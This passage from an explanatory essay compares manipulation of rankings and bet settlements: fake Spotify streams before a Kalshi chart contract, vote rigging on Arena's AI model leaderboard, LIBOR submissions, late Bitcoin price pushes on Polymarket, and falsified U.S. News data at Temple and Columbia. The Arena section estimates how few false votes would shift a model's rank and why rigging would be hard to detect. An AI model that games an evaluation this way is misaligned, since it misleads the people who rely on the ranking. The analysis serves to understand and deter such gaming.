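The case for a betting motive is circumstantial but fairly good. The streams came almost entirely from the country whose chart decided the contract, they arrived with two days of June left, and the contract required only one day in first place. Royalties are a weaker explanation, since a sudden rise to first place attracts attention and Spotify doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fake. Someone may still have wanted to promote the song, or to make money without expecting Spotify to notice.

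A bet on "Earrings" is weak evidence by itself. Kalshi lists dozens of contracts on Spotify and Billboard charts, so almost any fraud near the top of a major chart will coincide with a bet on it. Evidence that particular accounts bought contracts on Todd heavily just before the jump would be much stronger, and a payment from one of those traders to a seller of streams would practically settle the question. Kalshi has the trading records and Spotify knows which accounts played the song, so the two companies would have to share what they know.

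### How the companies and regulators responded

Spotify said it would pay no royalties on the fake streams. It asked Kalshi and Polymarket to remove its logo and make clear that it had no partnership with them. The most useful change may be adding more checks before publishing the charts, which a Spotify source described to *The Hollywood Reporter*. Those checks can stop a false result before anyone settles a bet on it.

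Kalshi said it was investigating and in touch with Spotify. In June it had already announced measures including better tools for whistleblowers and risk scores for markets that are easy to abuse. The Next Web points out that these may not have helped, because the manipulation took place on Spotify. Kalshi could have looked for unusual bets on Todd, but it had no way to inspect the accounts streaming the song.

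The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, had warned in a March 2026 advisory that some event contracts might tempt people to "manipulate or artificially influence the data" that settles them. Ashley Ebersole, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Benzinga that faking streams for a bet probably violates the federal ban on false reports that affect commodity prices. He thought paying real people to play the song on their own accounts would be "a gray area", because the listening would be real. He also said the exchanges had done nothing wrong. Benzinga has a data agreement with Kalshi.

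No charges or penalties over "Earrings" appear to have followed as of early December 2026. The closest later case concerned former congressman George Santos. According to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), he traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while making public statements about his plans, some of which were false or misleading. Kalshi found that he had made $17,839.57, banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356. Dawson (2026) reports in *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former Congressman George Santos* that the regulator also fined him and banned him from trading for three years.

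Kalshi's rules forbid members to trade on an outcome they can influence, which would also cover a trader who bought streams. But Kalshi's penalty for Santos was four times his profit. By itself, a fine of that size deters someone who cares only about average returns only if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. Santos was easy to catch because he was betting on his own attendance. It is much harder to connect a bet to someone who buys bots through a middleman.

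The BETS OFF Act, a bill in Congress, would ban bets on events where "an individual knows or controls the outcome". It's unclear whether that would cover a music chart, since nobody is supposed to control one. Betting on music has continued. Stereogum's *Phoebe Bridgers Weighs In On Kalshi Trader Who Made $30K* (2026) covers a trader's winnings from a bet on Bridgers's album sales.

### How far the comparison with Arena goes

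Arena's leaderboard, like Spotify's chart, is a ranking based on the activity of ordinary users, and traders can bet on the result. In both cases a private company decides which activity is genuine, and its corrections can come too late to affect the bets. The two rankings differ in how hard they are to manipulate and how easily an outsider would notice the manipulation.

| | Spotify's daily US chart | Arena's text leaderboard |
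|---|---|---|
| What a rigger has to fake | Plays of a song | Votes between two hidden models |
| Choice of target | A bot can play the song directly | The rigger has to take the pairs that Arena offers |
| Activity that counts | One day's streams | Votes collected over a model's time on the site |
| Fake activity needed | At most about 500,000 streams for "Earrings" | About 200 false wins to close a 7-point gap, for a model with 10,000 votes |
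| Size compared with real activity | Up to about 70% | About 2% |
| When the result decides the bet | Any day in June | Usually a set time at the end of the month |

Faking a single stream is easier than faking a vote, because a bot can play "Earrings" directly, while a vote rigger must first find and recognize the chosen model. The rigger also needs that model to be in first place at a particular time, unless the contract pays if a company leads on any day before a deadline. Those contracts have the same weakness as the June music market.

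But far fewer false votes may be enough, and someone like Davies would find them much harder to detect. If a model wins half of its 10,000 battles, the standard error of its win rate is half a percentage point. The "Earrings" jump was 11 standard deviations, but closing a 7-point gap in scores takes a shift of only about one percentage point in the win rate, or two standard errors. Scores move that much by chance, so a suspicious trader could point to the change but would need Arena's voting records to show that anything was wrong.

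Even with the records, Arena might have trouble proving that a vote was false, because a paid voter's choice could look like a sincere opinion, whereas a stream with no listener is clearly fake.

Arena sometimes has more time to catch false votes than Spotify has to catch fake streams. Fake streams affect a daily chart for one day, so a rigger has to send them all at once. False votes affect a model's score until Arena removes them, so a rigger can spread them over several weeks, but any that Arena removes before the bet's deadline won't help the rigger win.

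## LIBOR and Polymarket's crypto contracts

Nobody has shown that a bettor paid for the fake streams of "Earrings". The evidence of outcome manipulation is much stronger for LIBOR, an interest rate that bank traders nudged up or down to profit from their own positions, and for Polymarket's five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin. Both settlement sources have since changed, and researchers have measured what happened after the change for the Bitcoin contracts.

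### One interest rate from many opinions

LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what it cost large banks to borrow from each other. Every working day, for several currencies and loan periods, a panel of banks answered a question that began "At what rate could you borrow funds", as quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer. The results affected hundreds of trillions of dollars in financial products, including pensions, mortgages and savings, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025).

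The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) explains that a bank's LIBOR submitter had to weigh several sources of data and give an opinion to at least two decimal places. Often a range of figures was defensible.

To limit any one bank's influence, LIBOR's administrators dropped the highest and lowest quarter of the submissions and averaged the rest. Here is an invented example with eight banks, whose honest answers run from 2.96% to 3.03%:

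| | Dropped as too low | Averaged | Dropped as too high | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks honest | 2.96, 2.97 | 2.98, 2.99, 3.00, 3.01 | 3.02, 3.03 | 2.995% |
| The 2.98 bank submits 3.10 | 2.96, 2.97 | 2.99, 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 | 3.03, 3.10 | 3.005% |
| The 2.96 bank submits 3.10 | 2.97, 2.98 | 2.99, 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 | 3.03, 3.10 | 3.005% |

The 3.10 submission is excluded from the average, but it still raises the published rate because it pushes another bank's 3.02 into the middle group. Submitting 3.50 would have had the same effect. Trimming therefore limits one bank's influence on the rate but does not eliminate it.

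### What a thousandth of a percentage point was worth

The rate in the example rose by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. Even a tenth of that could be worth a lot of money to a trader, because the payments on many contracts equaled LIBOR times a very large sum. On $100 billion for three months, a shift of 0.1 basis points is worth

$$\$100{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 \times \frac{3}{12} = \$250{,}000.$$

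The $100 billion is only the figure used to calculate the interest, so a trader did not need that much money. The other party to the contract lost whatever the trader gained.

These contracts paid in proportion to the rate, unlike a bet on which AI model ranks first, so a trader gained from any shift in the right direction and did not have to wait for a close race. Trying to move the rate also took almost no effort, since the trader often only had to message a colleague.

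Many of those messages survived. Britain's Financial Services Authority published one exchange from October 2006 when it fined Barclays. In it, a trader at another firm asked a contact at Barclays for a low three-month dollar rate. Barclays' submission that day was half a basis point lower than the day before, and the trader promised to open a bottle of Bollinger. The dollar panel then had 16 banks, and the published rate was the average of the middle eight submissions. If Barclays' figure stayed among those eight, the change would have moved LIBOR by a sixteenth of a basis point, worth about $156,000 on $100 billion over three months.

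During the financial crisis, Barclays also submitted artificially low figures to protect its reputation, because a high figure would have suggested that other banks thought it was in trouble. This motive is closer to that of an AI developer, which gains from looking good on a leaderboard whether or not anyone has bet on it.

Barclays paid US and British authorities about $450 million in June 2012. UBS paid about $1.5 billion that December, and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion in 2015. These sums would deter most people who expected to get caught, but the Barclays fine came more than five years after the Bollinger message.

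### Why the Supreme Court quashed two convictions

Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, was the best-known defendant. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud in August 2015. He was sentenced to 14 years, later cut to 11, and served five and a half, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions*. Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, was sentenced to four years in 2019 over EURIBOR, a similar rate for the euro.

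On July 23, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions. Hayes admitted asking submitters for figures that would help his trades. His defense was that he wanted them to choose those figures from within the honest range, and that he had never agreed with anyone to submit a rate the submitter didn't believe. The trial judge effectively decided the case against him by telling the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by commercial advantage could not be a genuine answer.

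The UK Supreme Court held that a stated opinion is false only if the person doesn't hold it, and that the jury should have decided whether the submitters held the opinions they stated. The court did not find Hayes innocent, and said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him. The Serious Fraud Office will not seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025).

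The requests would have been a problem for anyone relying on the rate even if every submission had been within the honest range. In the eight-bank example, suppose a bank could defend any figure from 2.98 to 3.02. It could raise the published rate by a basis point, without lying, by choosing the top of the range. Preventing this requires either submitters with no interest in the result or a rate that doesn't depend on opinions, because a ban on false submissions would still allow it.

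### Rates based on actual loans

Regulators chose to move away from LIBOR, which relied on banks' opinions, and it had gone out of use by 2024. Its main US replacement is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans backed by US government debt. Britain uses SONIA, which is based on overnight borrowing by banks.

SOFR is the median rate, weighted by loan size, on loans that total more than a trillion dollars a day. To move it much, a trader would have to make or take very large loans at bad rates. Most SOFR derivatives also use the daily rates over the whole period, whereas a three-month LIBOR contract typically used one day's rate. Shifting SOFR by 9 basis points on a single day moves a three-month average by about 0.1 basis points.

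Basing a price on real transactions does not by itself prevent manipulation. The Bitcoin price that settled Polymarket's contracts came entirely from real trades, but for a few months in 2026 traders could profit by moving it for just seconds.

### A five-minute bet on Bitcoin

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays one dollar if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute round as at the start. A new round begins every fiveminutes, day and night. Until August, the contract compared a single price reading from the start of the round with a single reading from the end. Both readings came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

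If Bitcoin is only slightly below its starting price just before the second reading, someone who holds "up" contracts can buy Bitcoin to raise the price briefly and turn a losing bet into a winning one. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for signs of this in the 56 days from launch to April 8. They first posted the study on June 30, 2026, and updated it in November.

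Their data cover 16,073 rounds, more than 60 million transactions and 243,155 accounts on Polymarket, and every Bitcoin trade on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. They used Binance because its price stays close to Chainlink's, although the two ended on opposite sides of the starting price in about 15% of rounds. In the median round, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

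To manipulate a five-minute round, a trader only has to outweigh the last few seconds of Bitcoin trading. The median price change over a round was 0.066%, so moving the price by a few hundredths of a percent could decide many rounds.

### What changed in the last ten seconds

Dai and colleagues compared trading after the launch with trading between July and October 2025, before Polymarket listed any of these contracts. After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each round was 50% higher relative to the earlier part of the round. The price also moved 15% more in those seconds. On average, about a tenth of that move reversed in the ten seconds after the reading.

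The effect was strongest in rounds where pushing the price could change the result. In about 6% of rounds, the contract traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. The increase in late trading was about 3.9 times as large in these rounds as in the others, and a quarter of the price move reversed.

To find the rounds most likely to contain manipulation, the researchers calculated

$$\text{push intensity} = \frac{|\text{net buying in the last 10 seconds}|}{\text{median } |\text{net buying}| \text{ over the first 25 ten-second intervals}}$$

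where the bars mean that heavy selling counts as much as heavy buying. The typical round scored about 0.9. They labeled the top tenth, 1,613 rounds with scores of at least 16.11, as manipulated. Their net trading in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million, compared with $68,000 in the rest. They were also more common at night and on weekends, when fewer people trade and a push moves the price further.

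The researchers chose to label the top tenth of rounds this way, so the 10% share is not an estimate of how often people manipulated the price. "Heavily traded at the end" would be a more neutral description of these rounds. Some probably contain only a large ordinary trade.

The late trading often changed who won:

| Price of the favorite ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins, normal rounds | Underdog wins, heavy late trading against the favorite |
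|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% |

Heavy buying raises a price whatever the buyer's motive, so these upsets don't show that anyone was manipulating the contract. In rounds with a favorite at 90 cents or more, half of the heavy late trading backed the favorite. A manipulator would rarely need to do that, except to defend a bet against someone pushing the price the other way. The timing, the partial reversal and the concentration in undecided rounds are better evidence of motive.

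### Who won and who lost

Polymarket's public ledger shows how much each account made. Dai and colleagues classified 821 accounts as manipulators because each had taken part in at least five of the heavily traded rounds and made at least $2,000 in them. They used trading behavior to identify market makers, who earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell, and put everyone else in a "retail" group.

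| Group | Accounts | Profit in heavily traded rounds | Profit in normal rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Retail and others | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The first group made about $10,000 per account, and the retail group lost about $31 per account. Losses this small and scattered might be hard for the victims to notice.

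The $8.2 million figure is less certain than the evidence about late trading. The researchers chose these accounts for having won in the heavily traded rounds, and they acknowledge that some may have been lucky. They point out that the same accounts only broke even in normal rounds, but lucky accounts would too, because they weren't selected for their results in those rounds. Picking the best score out of 27 identical copies of a model creates the same selection problem.

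Separating the winners from the other traders also makes the retail group's losses look larger. Together, the two groups gained $0.6 million in the heavily traded rounds, all of it from market makers. With other cutoffs for classifying manipulators, the manipulator group's profit ranged from $4.1 million to $10.0 million, but each version still selected winners. A better test would choose the accounts from one month's results and check whether they kept winning the next month under the same rules.

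The profits also leave out fees and the cost of the Bitcoin trades. The 821 accounts made an average of $5,096 per heavily traded round, or about 0.3% of the $1.7 million in net Bitcoin trading. A manipulator who paid a 0.1% fee to buy that much Bitcoin and another 0.1% to sell it would spend about $3,400. Large traders often pay lower fees, but the true profits were probably well below $8.2 million.

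### Other explanations

News seems unlikely to fully explain the late trading. A price that moves on real news should stay at its new level, but part of this movement disappeared within ten seconds. There is also no reason to expect more news just before a Polymarket deadline, or in rounds that are nearly tied.

Dai and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that market makers were buying Bitcoin to hedge, meaning to cover what they would lose if its price rose. First, market makers built up their Polymarket positions gradually, but the Bitcoin trades came in a burst at the end. Second, when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract, so there is little to hedge. Third, the market makers' average exposure at the start of the last ten seconds was about 1,350 contracts, which could cost them at most about $1,400. The third reason seems the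 most convincing, because covering that loss would not take $1.7 million of Bitcoin.

The researchers also examined Polymarket's 15-minute contract in the months before the five-minute one existed. It used the same price source, but late trading rose by only 7% and they detected no reversal. Their theoretical model predicts a weaker effect in longer rounds, because the price has more time to move away from its starting level, and a push matters only if the price is still close to that level.

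The longer round probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Typical price changes grow with the square root of time, so near-ties should be about 40% less common after 15 minutes than after five, but the increase in late trading was 86% smaller. Traders may not have discovered the method yet.

The study's evidence doesn't link any particular Polymarket account to a particular Binance trade, because Polymarket's ledger doesn't show who was trading on Binance. It is strong evidence that people pushed the price to win these bets, but weaker evidence that any given one of the 821 accounts did so.

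### Averaging the price over a minute

On July 30, 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study, Polymarket announced that it would replace the single readings with a time-weighted average price, which weights each price by how long it lasted. The change took effect on August 7 and applied to both the starting and final prices. The five-minute contract first used a 30-second average, which Polymarket lengthened to 60 seconds on August 14.

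A push that lasts only part of the period has a proportionally smaller effect:

$$\text{change in the average} = \text{size of the push} \times \frac{\text{seconds it lasts}}{\text{seconds in the average}}$$

Suppose "up" will lose unless the final price rises by 0.03%. If the contract settles on a single reading, a trader has to raise Bitcoin's price by 0.03% for an instant. If it settles on a 60-second average, a trader who acts only in the last ten seconds has to raise the price six times as much, or 0.18%. The trader could instead hold the price 0.03% higher for the full minute, but would have to keep buying as other people sold.

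Pushing the price six times as far can cost more than six times as much. If the price moves in proportion to the amount of Bitcoin bought, the trader has to buy six times as much Bitcoin and overpays by six times as much on each coin. If the price then falls all the way back, the loss is 36 times as large. Real costs would differ, but the bet pays no more for the larger push.

Dai and colleagues used the switch as a natural experiment, comparing the 79 days before August 7 with the 79 days from August 14. They kept the original threshold of 16.11 for heavy late trading.

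| | Single reading, Feb 12 to Apr 8 | Single reading, May 20 to Aug 6 | 60-second average, Aug 14 to Oct 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in late trading since 2025 | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Increase in late price movement since 2025 | 15% | 7% | None detectable |
| Rounds with heavy late trading | 10.0% | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Upsets of a 90-cent favorite, heavy late trading against it | 34.2% | 27.1% | 2.5% |
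| Upsets of a 90-cent favorite, normal rounds | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

For rounds under the new rule, the researchers identified the favorite 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging begins, instead of ten seconds before. Heavy trading in the last ten seconds now produced at most a handful of extra upsets, and it was no longer concentrated in nearly tied rounds.

The 6.2% of rounds that still passed the threshold after the switch are a rough estimate of how often heavy late trading occurs innocently. If such trading was equally common before the switch, about 4% of rounds then contained a push that the new rule eliminated. That figure may be slightly too high, because trading earlier in the round increased after the switch, which by itself lowers push intensity.

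The researchers also followed 921 accounts that met their definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the switch. These accounts had made $7.4 million in the heavily traded rounds. After the switch, 323 were still trading, and the group made $8,000 in such rounds. Accounts chosen for past luck would also have stopped winning, so this drop is weaker evidence than the change in upsets.

Traders could have adapted by spreading their attempts to move the price over the whole minute. Dai and colleagues found slightly more trading in some of the earlier seconds, but this trading was no heavier in nearly tied rounds, where it would have been profitable. In the rounds with the heaviest trading over the full minute, about $5,700 moved between accounts per round, nearly the same as the roughly $5,600 in normal rounds.

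The experiment has no control group, because Polymarket changed its 15-minute and four-hour crypto contracts at the same time. The publicity may have scared some manipulators away, and the amount traded per round fell by 37%, which reduced what they could win. Neither seems enough to explain why late pushes so completely stopped changing results. The new rule is the most likely cause, though the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

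### A leaderboard read once at noon

Polymarket's year-end contract on the best AI model has a similar weakness, because it depends on one reading of Arena's leaderboard, at noon Eastern time on December 31. But averaging would do much less to stop false votes. Bitcoin's price tends to fall back after a push, so a manipulator has to keep paying to hold it up, whereas false votes count until Arena removes them. If Polymarket used the average score over the last week of December, someone who added 200 false wins before the week began would benefit from them on all seven days, and would need no more votes than for a single reading. The main advantage of averaging would be that Arena had more time to catch the false votes.

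Averaging would be more useful against sudden changes that don't involve false votes. If the contract paid the company that was first at noon on most of the last seven days of December, a model that reached first place on December 29 would lead on only three of them. An employee timing a launch to win a bet would have to launch at least a day earlier, which would give other traders more time to react.

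Manipulation of the leaderboard would also be much harder to detect from the results. The Bitcoin contract produced 288 rounds a day, enough to reveal a pattern even though no single round was conclusive. A monthly contract would take more than 1,300 years to produce as many results as Dai and colleagues had from 56 days.

Motive would also be harder to prove for leaderboard rigging than it was for LIBOR. LIBOR traders had to ask someone else in writing for what they wanted, which gave investigators evidence of motive that they might not have against a person who bets on a model and votes for it from their own accounts.

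## University rankings built on false data

U.S. News & World Report, which publishes the best-known ranking of American colleges, has relied on figures from universities that want a high rank, much as LIBOR relied on figures from banks that could profit from the result. Universities mostly report counts of students, teachers and classes, which an outsider can sometimes check, whereas banks submitted opinions, which could be honest even when they were self-serving.

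### One score from many figures

In the 2022 edition of the U.S. News ranking, 20% of a university's score came from a survey that asks college leaders to rate other institutions. Michael Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, traced the other 80% to data that the universities had collected themselves. They sent some of it to the federal government first and some directly to U.S. News.

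The figures come in different units, so U.S. News converts each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a university is above or below the average. It then multiplies the z-scores by their weights, adds them up and rescales the totals so that the highest is 100. Swarthmore College's *It’s the Number 1 time for Rankings* describes several further adjustments, but the core of the method is

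$$\text{total} = \sum_k w_k z_k, \qquad z_k = \frac{x_k - \text{average of } x_k}{\text{standard deviation of } x_k}$$

where *xₖ* is the university's figure for measure *k* and *wₖ* is the weight of that measure. A university that improves can still lose ground if the others improve more.

Here is an invented example of how one false figure can affect a ranking. Class size had a weight of 8% in 2022. Suppose U.S. News measured class size only by the share of classes with fewer than 20 students, and that this share averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

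| | Classes under 20 students | Class-size z-score | Average z-score on everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University A, true figure | 65% | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.460 |
| University B | 68% | 1.2 | 1.55 | 1.522 |
| University A, false figure | 83% | 2.2 | 1.50 | 1.556 |

University A overtakes B with a false figure, although B is better on class size and on the average of the other measures. To gain as much honestly, A would have to improve by about a tenth of a standard deviation on every other measure. Changing a number on a form costs nothing, and Thaddeus describes U.S. News's checks as cursory.

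### What a higher rank is worth

Researchers have better evidence on the value of a college's rank than on that of an AI model's. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) used changes in how U.S. News presented its college rankings as natural experiments. When U.S. News printed explicit ranks, moving up one place brought a college about 1% more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, the ranking had no effect on applications, even if readers also got the quality data and the method. The printed rank therefore seems to attract applicants independently of the college's underlying quality.

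For a college with 20,000 applications, rising one place would bring about 200 more. The extra applications don't automatically bring in money, because a full college can't admit more students, but they give it more choice of applicants. The students who pay the most may also care the most about rank. *Rethinking National University Rankings* cites research which found that applicants without financial aid were more likely to attend a college ranked even a few places higher, while applicants with aid responded less. The NBER paper *Ranking Affects the Financial Resources of Public Colleges* found that exposure in the U.S. News rankings also increased public colleges' funding.

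Most students don't follow the rankings closely. In a poll cited by Higher Ed Dive, 58% of high school seniors looking at colleges had actively considered rankings, but only 5% thought they could identify their first choice's rank. That is compatible with Luca and Smith's estimate of a 1% effect, which requires only a few students to change their minds.

### Temple's 100% test figure

Moshe Porat was dean of Temple University's Fox School of Business in Philadelphia from 1996 to 2018. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2021, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. Judge Chung's opinion for the court, *United States of America v. Moshe Porat* (2023), presents the trial evidence in the light most favorable to the government, as the law requires at that stage.

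Porat eventually abolished the committee that reviewed the data Fox sent to U.S. News and put one employee, who reported directly to him, in charge of the submissions. By 2014 Porat, that employee and another colleague had figured out how the U.S. News formula worked and were falsifying the figures that went into it. They reported that 100% of the online MBA students had taken the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, when the real share was much lower. They also misreported admission offers, student debt and undergraduate grades. For the part-time MBA, they mixed in data from two other programs, which made the students look more experienced.

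The online program rose from ninth to first in 2015 and stayed there for four years. The part-time program climbed from 53rd in 2014 to 7th in 2017. Fox advertised the ranks on billboards, and Porat posed with students in front of a banner that read "YOUR STOCK IS SOARING."

| Academic year | Online MBA students | Part-time MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 133 | 88 |
| 2017–18 | 336 | 194 |
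| 2018–19, after the exposure | 144 | 145 |
| 2019–20 | 106 | 117 |
| 2020–21 | not given | 89 |

The government estimated that the additional students paid nearly $40 million in tuition between 2014 and 2018. That figure attributes all the growth to the false rankings, though some students would probably have come anyway. The fall afterward is also an imperfect measure of the ranking's value, because applicants were reacting to the scandal as well as the lower rank. But two former students testified that they had chosen Fox because it was ranked first, and Porat replied "Good stuff" when a colleague told him by email that first place could add 100 to 200 students a year.

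Fox's first-place ranking also led to the exposure of its false data. On January 9, 2018, an article about the school's latest win mentioned the 100% figure, which other administrators knew was false. Porat held a celebratory toast against their advice. The next day they decided to tell U.S. News, which removed the online program's rank two weeks later. When Fox returned to the rankings, both programs ranked 41st.

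Porat argued on appeal that a ranking isn't property and that the students had received the education they paid for. The court answered that Porat had sought the students' tuition money, and that a jury could reasonably decide they were also paying for a highly ranked degree. The court also found it irrelevant that the money went to the university and that Porat had deceived U.S. News to get money from students. The same reasoning might apply to an AI company that gave a leaderboard false information and then used its rank to win paying customers.

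Porat received 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*. The fine was less than 1% of the estimated extra tuition, so the prison term is the part likely to deter another dean. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won’t review the fraud conviction of former dean* (2025).

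### A mathematician checks Columbia's figures

Columbia University entered the U.S. News ranking in 18th place in 1988 and had reached second by the 2022 edition. Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, wondered why it had risen so far and compared the figures Columbia had given U.S. News with other data it had made public.

Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, the highest share of any university in the top 100. Its online class directory listed the enrollment of every course, so Thaddeus compiled the figures in a spreadsheet. The directory didn't show which graduate courses had undergraduates in them and should therefore count. He calculated the share twice, first assuming that undergraduates took no graduate courses and then that they took all of them, and got 62.7% and 66.9%. The uncertainty about graduate courses therefore could not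 explain the difference from Columbia's reported figure.

| Measure | Weight | Columbia's report to U.S. News | Thaddeus's figure | Columbia's figure in September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes under 20 students | 8%, with other class sizes | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | 57% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most about 96% | 95.3% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% | not given |
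| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 | not given |

The 74.1% came from Columbia's own report to the government, which listed 1,662 part-time faculty outside the medical school. Columbia had reported 173 to U.S. News.

Officials first defended the 100% figure by saying that they had rounded it up, which the blog post *The 100 percent figure was rounded up* (2022) mocked. In June, Columbia announced that it would not submit data that year. On September 9, it admitted in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and faculty degrees. The 57% in that statement is for fall 2021, a later period than the 82.5%, so the difference between them does not exactly measure the error.

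Three days later U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th, as BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking* reported. U.S. News had to rank Columbia without a new submission, so the 16-place drop doesn't show how much the false data had raised its rank. Thaddeus thought the new rank was as meaningless as the old one. He said in Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions* (2022) that it would be "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

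Columbia agreed in 2025 to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students, Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported. The settlement covered about 22,000 people who were undergraduates between 2016 and 2022. If all applied, each would get about $273 after likely legal fees, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025). The public evidence of intent is much weaker for Columbia than for Temple. Every discrepancy Thaddeus found favored Columbia, which is hard to explain as random error, but the university has admitted only to bad methods.

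### Accurate figures that still flatter

Some of the data that helped Columbia was accurate. U.S. News based 22.6% of the score on graduation rates, but left out students who had transferred from other colleges. Transfers made up over 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates in fall 2020. Among students who entered in 2012–13, 85% of transfers graduated within six years, compared with 96% of other students. Including transfers would have lowered Columbia's graduation rate to 92% and its rank on that measure from 6th to 26th.

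U.S. News chose to leave transfer students out of graduation rates, so Columbia broke no rule by excluding them, just as an AI developer breaks none by publishing only its best private test score. A university could exploit this by admitting weaker students as transfers and collecting their tuition without lowering its graduation rate, though Thaddeus concedes that it would be difficult to prove that Columbia admitted more transfers for this reason.

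Universities can also change their practices to rise in the rankings. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *U.S. News & World Report Best Colleges Ranking*, Clemson University in South Carolina set a public goal of reaching the top 20, cut class sizes and changed how it presented teachers' salaries. Arizona State tied its president's pay to a rise in the rankings, according to the same article. Of Clemson's two changes, only the smaller classes could help students learn more.

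Even the class-size measure could reward a change that didn't help most students. Thaddeus gives the example of a university with 90 classes of 5 students and 10 classes of 500. It could truthfully report that 90% of its classes were small, although 5,000 of its 5,450 places were in the classes of 500. The university would have received full credit for cutting a class from 20 students to 19 but no credit for cutting one from 500 to 400.

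Thaddeus writes that elite universities also drove their acceptance rates down to "absurdly low levels" when U.S. News rewarded selectivity. U.S. News later dropped that measure and gave graduation rates more weight. He expects this change to lead universities to pass students who haven't earned passing grades.

### Withdrawals and new formulas

Yale Law School stopped cooperating with the U.S. News law school rankings in November 2022. Other law schools followed, including Harvard and Georgetown, and several medical schools and a few undergraduate colleges also withdrew. They said they objected mostly to what the rankings rewarded, rather than to false data. U.S. News said it would rank schools whether or not they cooperated.

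Volt's *Considering the Long-Term Impact of Rankings Changes* reports that 99 of the top 100 national universities still supplied data to the main undergraduate ranking for its 2024 edition, published in September 2023. Across all ranked colleges, the share supplying data fell only from 83.5% to 79.9%. A university that withdraws alone gives up influence over its own figures, while its rivals keep influence over theirs.

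For that edition U.S. News dropped five measures, including class size and faculty degrees, the two that Columbia had admitted getting wrong. It also relied more on federal data. But Kelchen (2023), in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, notes that U.S. News still preferred colleges' own figures for faculty pay, the share of full-time faculty and the number of students per teacher. If a college didn't supply them, U.S. News used government data that counted faculty differently. Kelchen, who edits the data for a competing ranking, expected colleges to work out whether supplying their own figures or leaving them out suited them better.

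The survey of college leaders kept its 20% weight, although some leaders had tried to game it by giving other colleges low ratings, much as a vote rigger on Arena can vote against a rival model. Its response rate had fallen from 68% in 1989 to about 31% in 2023.

U.S. News kept largely the same formula for its 2026 edition, according to UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking*. For the 2027 edition, published in September 2026, it replaced a measure of student debt with a measure of graduates' earnings from a federal database. The American Bazaar's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot after 15 years* (2026) reports that the new measure compares graduates who studied similar subjects, so a college can't improve its score just by closing its low-paying departments. MIT ranked first, and Columbia tied for 12th.

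There appears to be no study of whether universities misreport less than they did before 2023. The changes must have removed some opportunities to gain by misreporting, since a false class-size figure no longer improves a university's ranking. They also removed the ranking reward for actually making classes smaller.

Using federal data solves only part of the problem, because universities also supply much of the data. Columbia told the government that it had spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Thaddeus found that this figure included much of the $1.2 billion Columbia's financial statements listed as the cost of treating patients. U.S. News then used the government figure for a measure worth 10% of the score. Earnings data are safer in this respect because universities don't report them.

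### What an imperfect ranking tells applicants

U.S. News defends its rankings as useful despite their faults. LaMont Jones, its managing editor for education, called the 2027 edition a "vital decision-making tool" that gives families data on outcomes, cost and academic quality. U.S. News also defends its survey of college leaders, arguing that reputation reflects things other measures miss, such as innovative teaching.

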